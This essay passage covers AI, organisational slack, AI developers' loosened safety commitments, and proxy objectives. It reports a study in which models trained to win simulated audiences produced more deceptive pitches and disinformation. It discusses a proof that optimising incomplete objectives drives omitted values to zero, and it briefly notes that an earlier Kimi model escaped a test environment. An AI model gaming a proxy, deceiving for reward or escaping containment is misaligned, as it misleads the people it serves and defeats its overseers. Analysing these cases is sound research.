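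Fritz Machlup argued in *Theories of the Firm* (1967) that whether managers have this freedom depends less on whether owners supervise them than on whether they have urgent worries about earnings. He said it requires that newcomers be unlikely to enter the industry and that no existing firm be growing so fast that it has to take its competitors' customers. Taxes also matter, because a higher tax on profits makes other spending cheaper for the owners. An extra dollar spent on staff costs them 80 cents at a tax rate of 20% and 50 cents at a rate of 50%.

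The model applies equally well to managers who would rather have a depot than a chauffeur. Machlup believed that managers spent a good part of their excess profits on causes they considered worthy, though he saw no way to predict which causes or how much. But managers who gained more freedom from the takeover laws discussed earlier mostly seem to have used it for a quiet life.

### Waste, spare cash and experiments

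Some slack exists that nobody chose. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, collected cases of firms that could have produced much more with the same equipment and workforce. International Labour Organization teams visited factories in Asia and the Middle East and rearranged machines, reduced waste or changed how workers were paid. They often cut unit labour costs by more than 25% without new capital. By comparison, one estimate Leibenstein cites put the annual loss from monopoly pricing in the United States at 0.07% of national product. He warns that the factories may not have been typical, and some of the changes involved extra inputs.

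A firm can evidently survive for years with costs well above the minimum. But its managers can't redirect money they don't know they are wasting, so the slack Leibenstein described gives directors a choice only after somebody finds it.

Michael Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defines *free cash flow* as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. He argues that managers would rather use this cash to expand than hand it to shareholders, because a bigger company gives them more power and usually more pay. His main example is the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. The companies had too much capacity and plenty of cash, and they kept exploring even though, by one set of estimates, what they found was worth less than 60 to 90 cents per dollar spent. Exxon also bought an office equipment maker,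 and Mobil bought a retailer. Jensen proposes takeovers and debt as remedies. Debt pushes managers to pay out cash because skipping an interest payment, unlike cutting a dividend, risks bankruptcy.

Jensen judges spending by what it does for shareholders, so he would also count a depot kept open for the town's sake as waste. His example of the oil executives still weakens the case that slack protects better goals, because they had a real choice and used it to run larger companies.

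Some slack can also help a firm compete. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found an inverted U, with the most innovation at moderate levels of slack. They argue that spare resources let people experiment but also make managers less strict about dropping bad projects. A study of two companies can't show where the peak lies for others, and Suzuki lists earlier and later studies that found positive, negative and U-shaped relationships between slack and innovation or risk-taking. If Nohria and Gulati are right, competition would not favour firms with no slack, because those firms would invent less. But a firm that needs its slack to develop its next product can't also use it to support a town.

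### One saving, several outcomes

Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, could produce its output for as little as 80 and must give its investors a return of 8. Its slack is 100 − 80 − 8 = 12. AI then cuts the minimum cost to 70 without changing output. The table shows the resulting slack under different conditions. Its last column is for a firm that could automate the work but keeps spending 80 because it wants people to do it.

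| Situation | Revenue | Required return | Slack at lowest cost | Slack if the firm still spends 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 100 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Prices hold | 100 | 8 | 22 | 12 |
| Customers get the whole saving | 90 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Rivals force prices down to the new minimum | 78 | 8 | 0 | −10 |
| Prices hold, but investors demand the saving | 100 | 18 | 12 | 2 |

The saving is the same in every case, so efficiency alone doesn't determine how much slack the firm ends up with. If revenue falls by a multiple *p* of the saving and investors still require 8, slack becomes

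12 + 10 × (1 − *p*).

When *p* is 1, customers get the whole saving and the firm has as much slack as before. The firm loses all its slack only when *p* reaches 2.2, which means that prices fall by more than twice what the firm saved. This could happen if AI also removes whatever kept rivals out. With free entry, revenue would have been 88 instead of 100 even before AI, so the firm would lose its old slack along with the new saving.

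Having people do the work cost the firm nothing extra before AI, but afterwards it costs 10 a year. The firm can easily afford this if prices hold, and can just about afford it if customers get the whole saving. If rivals force prices down to the new minimum, a firm that keeps its staff falls 10 short every year. A board might not have thought of employing people as one of its goals before it cost the firm money.

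### How AI could reduce slack

Williamson notes that a better way of organizing work raises profits at first, but imitation can bring returns back down to the competitive level. A firm's advantage from AI will probably be short-lived, because its rivals can rent the same models by the month. AI could also undermine both of Machlup's conditions by letting newcomers start with few staff and letting an ambitious competitor expand without hiring.

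The AI supplier may also take part of the saving. If it charges 6 of the 10 that the firm in the example saves, the firm's minimum cost is 76 rather than 70. In the model of *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), where firms adapt a provider's AI model for their own products, cheaper computing power can reduce the firms' profits. It lowers the cost of adaptation, but it also changes what the provider charges for its model and what the firms can charge their customers.

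Investors could also find slack more easily. Suzuki reports that economists in Jensen's tradition worry that budgets and audits miss much of it, because managers decide how to use it. An AI system that compared a company's costs line by line with those of similar companies could give shareholders a fair idea of the minimum, and they could then ask for 18 instead of 8.

Head offices have done something similar to their own divisions for decades. Williamson put less weight on his theory of managerial discretion after reading the historian Alfred Chandler on how companies such as DuPont and General Motors reorganized. Their general offices monitored each division and moved cash to whichever used it best, and Williamson suspected that this had restrained managers more than outside reforms had. AI could extend such monitoring to every depot and shift. Spare money would then move from depot managers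 to head office, so the company might have as much slack as before, with fewer people deciding how to use it.

Automated cost-cutting could be more persistent than cost-cutting by people. Some of the factories in Leibenstein's cases went back to their old methods after the visiting experts left, because nobody was motivated to keep the new ones going. An AI system instructed to reduce costs would keep looking for savings every day. It would treat a spare driver, a half-empty depot and a long-serving clerk as costs to cut unless its instructions protected them. The directors might have wanted to keep all three but never had to say so.

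### How AI could add to slack

A firm keeps more of the saving if its rivals can't follow quickly. Buying access to a model is easy, but a firm also has to reorganize its work around it and train its staff, which can cost money for some time before it pays off. Suppose the change temporarily raises the firm's costs from 80 to 84. With revenue of 100, it still has slack of 8. A competitor with the same costs and revenue of 90 would fall 2 short, and might never complete the change without a loan. Firms that already have slack are therefore better placed to gain more.

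Market power has the same effect on prices. Revenue could stay near 100 while costs fall if only large firms can afford to build their own systems, or if pricing agents learn to avoid undercutting each other, as they did in some of the simulations described earlier. Customers would then pay for whatever the firm did with its slack, whether that was a town's depot or an executive's jet.

AI could also make side aims cheaper, so that the same slack would pay for more of them. Without its depot, the freight company would earn $1 million a year. If better routing cut the extra cost of the depot from $2 million to $500,000, the company could keep it and still earn $500,000. Whether this would satisfy the directors depends on how the cost came down. If the saving came from replacing everyone who worked at the depot, the depot would stay open but the town would lose the jobs there.

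### Margins, sales and working hours

Company announcements about how much AI will save are forecasts. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to avoid relying on hype by using annual reports, in which US law forbids materially false statements. They took the passages on AI from the reports of 510 large companies between 2016 and 2025, and an AI model scored each company in each year from 1 (no evidence of adoption) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Two thirds of these were technology companies.

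Net profit margins followed a J-curve: they dipped at the lower levels of adoption and were higher at companies that used AI in production or had embedded it deeply. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee, so there is no sign that adopters were making the same sales with noticeably fewer people. They stress that these are associations, and profitable companies may be better able to afford AI.

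The scoring may also explain part of the link. A company could score 4 only if it stated that it expected savings or revenue from AI, and 5 only if AI was central to its financial performance. A company whose AI projects made money would more easily meet these conditions than one whose projects failed.

A higher margin doesn't necessarily mean more slack, either. Suppose the firm in the example had been spending its whole slack of 12 on extra staff, and so reported a profit of 8. If an AI system finds this spending and the firm cuts it, the profit rises to 20 and the margin from 8% to 20%. The firm has the same slack as before, but it now shows up as profit, and if investors come to expect 20 every year, the firm will have no slack left. To learn how much of AI's savings competition makes firms pass on to customers, researchers would have to track both costs and product prices, and the company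 accounts that Yu and colleagues used don't contain product prices.

Experiments give better evidence of cause, but on narrower questions. In the online retail experiments of *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a chatbot that answered questions before a sale raised the share of shoppers who bought something by 21.7%. AI-generated product descriptions raised it by 1.3%. The average order stayed the same size. The experiments measured sales, not profit. Some of the extra customers might otherwise have bought from a competitor, and a retailer would lose that part of the gain once its competitors had chatbots too.

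Workers can hold slack as well, in the form of higher pay, shorter hours or an easier pace. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses time diaries that about 124,000 Americans outside the technology sector each kept for one day between 2004 and 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, people in occupations more exposed to AI began to work longer hours. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. Workers in more exposed occupations also earned higher wages, but they had less leisure.

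The increase in hours was larger where a few employers dominated hiring and where firms faced strong competition for customers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the gains went to employers in the first case and mostly to consumers in the second. This fits the example, in which a firm that has to lower its prices has little left to share. But they inferred this largely from working hours and did not track the money directly. Their measure of exposure to AI compares job descriptions with AI patents, so it doesn't record whether anyone used AI. The diaries also end in 2023, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

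Closer monitoring seems to have contributed to longer working hours. When people began working from home during the pandemic in 2020, hours rose more in jobs suited to remote work and more exposed to AI monitoring tools. Those workers probably lost some of the easier pace that Leibenstein would have counted as inefficiency.

### Who decides how to use it

New slack widens a firm's choice of goals only while the firm keeps it. Managers can keep it by hiding it in costs or persuading investors to wait, but both become harder when investors can estimate the firm's minimum costs themselves. In large listed companies, much of the slack will probably go to the owners. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* notes that companies that have reached the stage of distributing cash dominate the stock market.

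Owners can spend their dividends on any goal they like, as the strategy-stealing argument supposes, but the money may be too scattered to do what the firm could have done with it. Suppose AI saves the freight company $2 million a year, which is what it costs to keep the depot. If the company pays this out to 10,000 equal shareholders, each gets $200. Most might want the depot to stay open, but none can pay for it alone. A family or foundation that owned the whole company could pay for it out of the same dividend.

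## How AI developers' stated missions have fared under competition

Several AI developers began by promising to put something ahead of profit. Google ruled out AI weapons, OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit, and Anthropic said it would pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Each later dropped or loosened its commitment while competing with the others.

Competition might have forced these changes. But a company might have wanted the change anyway and used competition as an excuse, or it might have decided that the commitment was a mistake. Only a forced change would show that competition had determined the company's goal.

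### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google faced an outcry, much of it from its own staff, over Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It withdrew the promise on 4 February 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that the deleted passage was titled "AI applications we will not pursue". The new principles instead promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

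Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika gave the reasons for the deletion in a blog post. According to The Verge, they wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 and that democracies should lead its development, and referred to a global competition. In a letter to Google, Senator Markey's office objected that the post barely mentioned the deletion itself.

Staff protests helped bring about Google's pledge, but the company could withdraw it without approval from its staff or anyone else.

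Competition probably didn't force this change. Google had kept the pledge for more than six years, and its parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so it could afford to turn down weapons work. The competition described in the blog post also seems to be mainly between countries. That might be a good reason for an American company to help its government, but in that case Google chose to help. Hassabis and Manyika may sincerely have changed their minds, but saying that the technology had evolved doesn't explain why weapons had become acceptable.

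### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it limited its investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. It removed the limit in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and about 26% of its shares. Microsoft got 27% and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Nolan's *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025).

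OpenAI's stated reason for its recapitalization was mostly money. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chairman, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion and wrote that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He also wrote that the deal let the company "keep pushing the frontier of AI" (quoted in *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization*).

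The official mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, did not change. But the limit on returns would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which is most likely if AGI is built. The Foundation would then share the profits with other investors instead of receiving everything above the limit. OpenAI could reply that a quarter of a successful company is worth more than all the surplus of one that ran out of money. This is the strategy-stealing argument again, in which a developer raises capital as its rivals do and spends the proceeds on its mission later.

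Outsiders had some power over this change. Former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block an earlier plan, as Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the non-profit in control. Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?* (2025) attributes the reversal to "fierce backlash". OpenAI completed the restructuring with the non-profit still in control, so the business evidently did not need to end that control to survive. It is harder to say whether it needed to remove the limit on returns. Google can pay for AI out of its other profits, but OpenAI depends on investors, who might have gone elsewhere if the limit had stayed.

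The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) describes the non-profit as "holding the authority that guides our future". OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that this formal authority gives the non-profit effective control. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. This suggests that the board had little control over him, because it could not dismiss him without losing the company.

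### Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*. Directors of an ordinary company can lose in court if they openly put philanthropy ahead of investors' returns, as craigslist's did. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must instead balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

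In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

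Public benefit corporation status lets directors pursue the public benefit but puts little pressure on them to do so. The law doesn't say how much weight to give shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit, and in Delaware only shareholders can sue over the balance. The status also does nothing to attract customers or capital, so competition constrains the company as much as before.

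Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

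The trust therefore protects the mission better from outside investors than from the founders. Unlike the foundations that own Carlsberg or Bosch, it also has no claim on the company's profits.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The original version, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

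The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. But Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. One company might be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, considers reliable protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also wrote that it had put its existing safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost, so competition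 had not yet made its commitments unaffordable.

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
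| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A simple example shows when such commitments can work. Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or to race, and each values the outcome at 4 if both are careful, 2 if both race and 1 if it alone is careful. A developer that values racing alone at 3 will be careful as long as it expects the other to be, while one that values racing alone at 5 will race whatever the other does. Anthropic's policy describes a developer of the first kind. But two such developers can still race if neither trusts the other to be careful, and outsiders cannot easily tell them from developers who would race anyway.

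The first situation in the table may be rare. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that, on 3 December 2026, the best model anyone could download was only about three months behind Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can remove directors but can't veto changes. However, it must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those other developers are already creating. This safeguard is unusual because it adds a check on the argument a company would make if it were using competition as an excuse.

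Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was one reason for the change, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". This may be true, but competitors were also the most likely reason a pause would ever hurt the company, so a promise to pause that lapses when rivals keep going binds it mainly when pausing would do it little harm.

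There is also evidence of a reasoned change of mind. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments in the first place. But Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them, so the company may appear to have changed its mind because different people are now making the decision.

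Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it had more discretion than its explanation implied. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced further voluntary steps, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

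Anthropic was in a better position to make this pause than most developers. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used, and Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion in October. But he also estimates that it has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing, so it could not go long without revenue growth. Pausing general release also sets the company back less than pausing training would, because it can keep improving its models in private.

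### Moonshot's restraint

The Chinese company Moonshot added a restriction under similar pressure. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download and modify it. Moonshot found that its models had become better at hacking as a side effect of general training, so it removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's hacking test, while the released model solved 81%.

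Kimi K3.1 Pro did well despite the cut. Raschka found that it led all open-weight models on one general index on 3 December 2026, scoring 337, ahead of Amazon's Ergo at 323. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on another general index at its launch in October. But the cut lost Moonshot a lead in hacking. By its own count, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%, between Kimi's results with and without the cut.

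Moonshot's choice easily passes the survival test but only partly passes the difference test. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But it still solved 81% of them, compared with 33.3% for the previous Kimi, so Moonshot released a far better hacking tool than before. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the cut more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests. Attackers can also use DeepSeek's model instead, since it is available to download.

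Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, saying it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have had commercial reasons too. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Moonshot must have removed the data from the training set before the proposal, because it still had to train the model, but it could have seen the rules coming. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and an earlier Kimi model had escaped a test environment. A company in that position might limit hacking skills simply to stay out of trouble.

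### What would separate a reason from an excuse

The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Evidence | Forced by competition | Excuse | Change of mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of keeping the commitment | Threatens the company | Affordable | Could be anything |
| Internal records from before the change | Forecasts of lost customers or funding | Plans for business that the commitment blocked | Arguments that the commitment did not work |
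| Conduct once rivals accept the same limit | Restores the commitment | Finds another reason not to | Explains why it is still a mistake |

The companies' internal records would probably be the best evidence, particularly any estimate of what keeping the commitment would have cost. Public statements are weaker evidence, because all three kinds of company could truthfully say that competition was fierce. More than one explanation can be correct. On Frankfurt's principle, an executive who already wanted weapons contracts could not blame the market, even if competition would have made them necessary anyway.

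On the public evidence, Google's change looks the least forced. OpenAI did need capital, but it first tried to give up more of the non-profit's control than that need required. Anthropic changed its policy because of competition it expected, not because competition had already made pausing too expensive, and it explained the change partly by a forecast and partly by a change of mind. But its policy makes the last row of the table unusually easy to check. Amodei has called for laws that would limit the pace of every developer. If governments pass them and rivals become demonstrably safer, Anthropic has said it will match those rivals even if that means delay.

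## What is lost when human goals become measurable objectives

Even a company that keeps its mission has to decide what to check each month. OpenAI wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, but its managers can't look up that benefit the way they can look up revenue, users and test scores. A *proxy measure* is a quantity that stands in for a goal because people can count it. The freight company might want to serve its customers well and count the deliveries that arrive on time, just as an army might want to win a war and count enemy dead. If bonuses, investors or an AI system's training then reward the count, the company may drift away from the goal its board chose without anyone deciding to change it.

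### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

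In the model, an employee puts effort *t*₁ into a measured task and *t*₂ into an unmeasured one. The employer sees only *t*₁ plus some random error, and pays a fixed salary plus *α* for each measured unit. The employee does more of the measured task until another unit would cost him as much as it pays. He gets nothing extra for the unmeasured task, so he does only as much of it as he is willing to do anyway. The best reward for the employer to offer is

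*α* = (*B*₁ − *d*·*B*₂) / (1 + *R*),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on each task, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. *R* is zero if the measure is exact or the employee doesn't mind risk. It grows as the measure gets noisier, because the employer then has to compensate him for depending on luck.

Suppose *R* is zero, and an extra unit of effort is worth $10 to a school if spent on tested skills and $8 if spent on untested ones. The best reward is $6 if each unit spent on tested skills displaces half a unit spent on untested skills, and $2 if it displaces a whole unit. If teaching tested skills instead makes it easier to teach untested ones, so that each unit adds half a unit of that work, the best reward rises to $14. Measuring one task therefore does harm only when the tasks compete for the same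 effort.

If an employee finds all effort equally tiring, he will put all of it into whichever task pays better. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he is courteous or attentive to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing early, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The fixed price works only because the model assumes that people are willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

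The same reasoning may explain why fast-food chains reward franchisees and managers differently. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's pay the company at most 10% of their sales and keep the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. A franchisee has a stake in the restaurant's future, but a manager whose pay depended on this year's sales might let the restaurant run down.

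A simple example shows how much value can be lost. Suppose the value of the freight company's service is the square root of the effort it puts into measured tasks, such as punctuality, plus the square root of the effort it puts into unmeasured ones, such as helping customers with unusual problems:

| Share of effort on measured tasks | Value from 100 units | Value from 200 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
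| 50% | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| 90% | 12.6 | 17.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 14.1 |

The shortfall from doing only measured tasks grows from 4.1 to 5.9 when capacity doubles. If AI doubles the company's capacity and all of it goes into punctuality, customers get only what the original capacity could have given them if split evenly between punctuality and unmeasured tasks. But keeping 10% of effort for unmeasured tasks avoids almost two thirds of the loss.

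### Leaving something out of an objective

In this example the service still improves as capacity grows, but more slowly than it could. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under some conditions more optimization makes things worse without limit.

In one model, the world is described by a list of attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes far enough means lowering others. The person gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective will be at its lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting it could have gone towards the objective.

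That need not be a disaster. The theorem predicts one when three further conditions hold:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is closed and bounded.)
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
3. The system keeps going until its objective is as high as it can get.

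Then, for any level of utility, however low, the person ends up at or below it if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective that rises with the attributes it includes, and for every method of optimizing it. The first condition is common. It holds, for example, when each attribute matters less the more of it there is and a few technical requirements are met.

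The freight example doesn't meet the second condition, because the company can't put less than zero effort into helping customers, and at zero it loses only the value of that help. The example would come closer if the neglected task were maintaining the brakes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a service that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designer tells the system to maximize revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. At first this helps, and the total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each at about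 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start, though the measured part has risen from 2 to 14.1.

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which can't specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both have to turn their intentions into terms that guide another agent's behaviour.

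Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the system hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. The second is to keep changing the objective, with the person picking the attributes that matter most at each step and the system working on those until the next check. In the content example, the designer would switch to diversity and well-being once they became scarce. This second remedy is sure to help only if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between checks.

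Setting a goal is then a continuing job, which takes people's time and limits how fast the system can work. A company whose rivals check less often may find it hard to give up that time or speed.

### When cost stood in for illness

A target that leaves something out can do harm even when a system predicts it well. US health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people's care usually costs more, and insurers already record costs.

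Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the algorithm's cost-based scores with patients' medical records at a large hospital. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. Among patients who scored just high enough to qualify automatically for the programme, Black patients therefore had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

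The researchers then trained a similar algorithm to predict chronic illnesses instead of cost, and the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%. The choice of target clearly made a difference, and nothing in the study suggests that competition had dictated the use of cost, which was convenient and looked reasonable. The case also counts against blaming measurement itself, because the researchers found the flaw by measuring something else.

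### Training models to win customers, votes and likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when training rewards a model for winning an audience. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to these sources. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

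Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience of 20 characters. Each character read two versions of a message, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model learns only from the version that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that produced it. *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict what each character thought of both versions.

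The paper's summary reports that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These figures need some care. The "6.3%" means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, not that anyone's sales grew by 6.3%. The sales and election figures also combine different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points had 5.7% more misrepresentation, while the 14.0% rise came from a run that gained 5.9 points. The table below keeps each run's results together, using text feedback throughout:

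| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Problem | Share of messages before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |
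| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In sales, misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to dismiss as chance. One of those posts reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. Across both models, problems increased in nine of ten comparisons, with Llama's social media posts as the exception.

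Deception did not always help. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen misrepresented products over 50% more often, but its pitches won only 50.1% of the time. So training may have produced, as a side effect, some deception that did nothing to persuade anyone.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again on average, but disinformation in elections did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the messages. To detect disinformation, it checked only whether a message contained figures that were missing from the source. This test would have flagged a true figure from elsewhere and missed a false claim without numbers, so the researchers' own measure is also a proxy.

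The gain in persuasion carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Human participants compared pitches from Llama before and after text feedback, and preferred the later version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. But neither these people nor the simulated customers received the product, so they couldn't return it, leave a bad review or remember the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might also know enough to spot a made-up claim and punish it. A simulated audience may prefer a message because it resembles the audience model's own style.

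The experiments therefore can't show whether deception would be profitable in a market with repeat customers. They may be more realistic for a market where AI agents do the shopping, since the buyers there would also be models.

### Wanting the measure itself

In the cases so far, people still want what the measure leaves out. The school wants its students to be curious, and the hospital wants to help the sickest patients. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a further change, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and lets that version take over. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about the number of steps instead.

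One of Nguyen's examples comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Schools used to pursue different missions, so applicants had to think about what kind of legal education they wanted. Once a magazine ranked all the schools on one scale, many applicants simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

Nguyen objects that people who adopt an institution's measures as their own goals let the institution decide what matters to them. Institutions design measures to be easy to collect and compare, and have no reason to fit them to any particular person's life. A clear measure can also help. Someone who exercises more because of a step counter may be glad to have it, as long as she can ignore it when her knees hurt.

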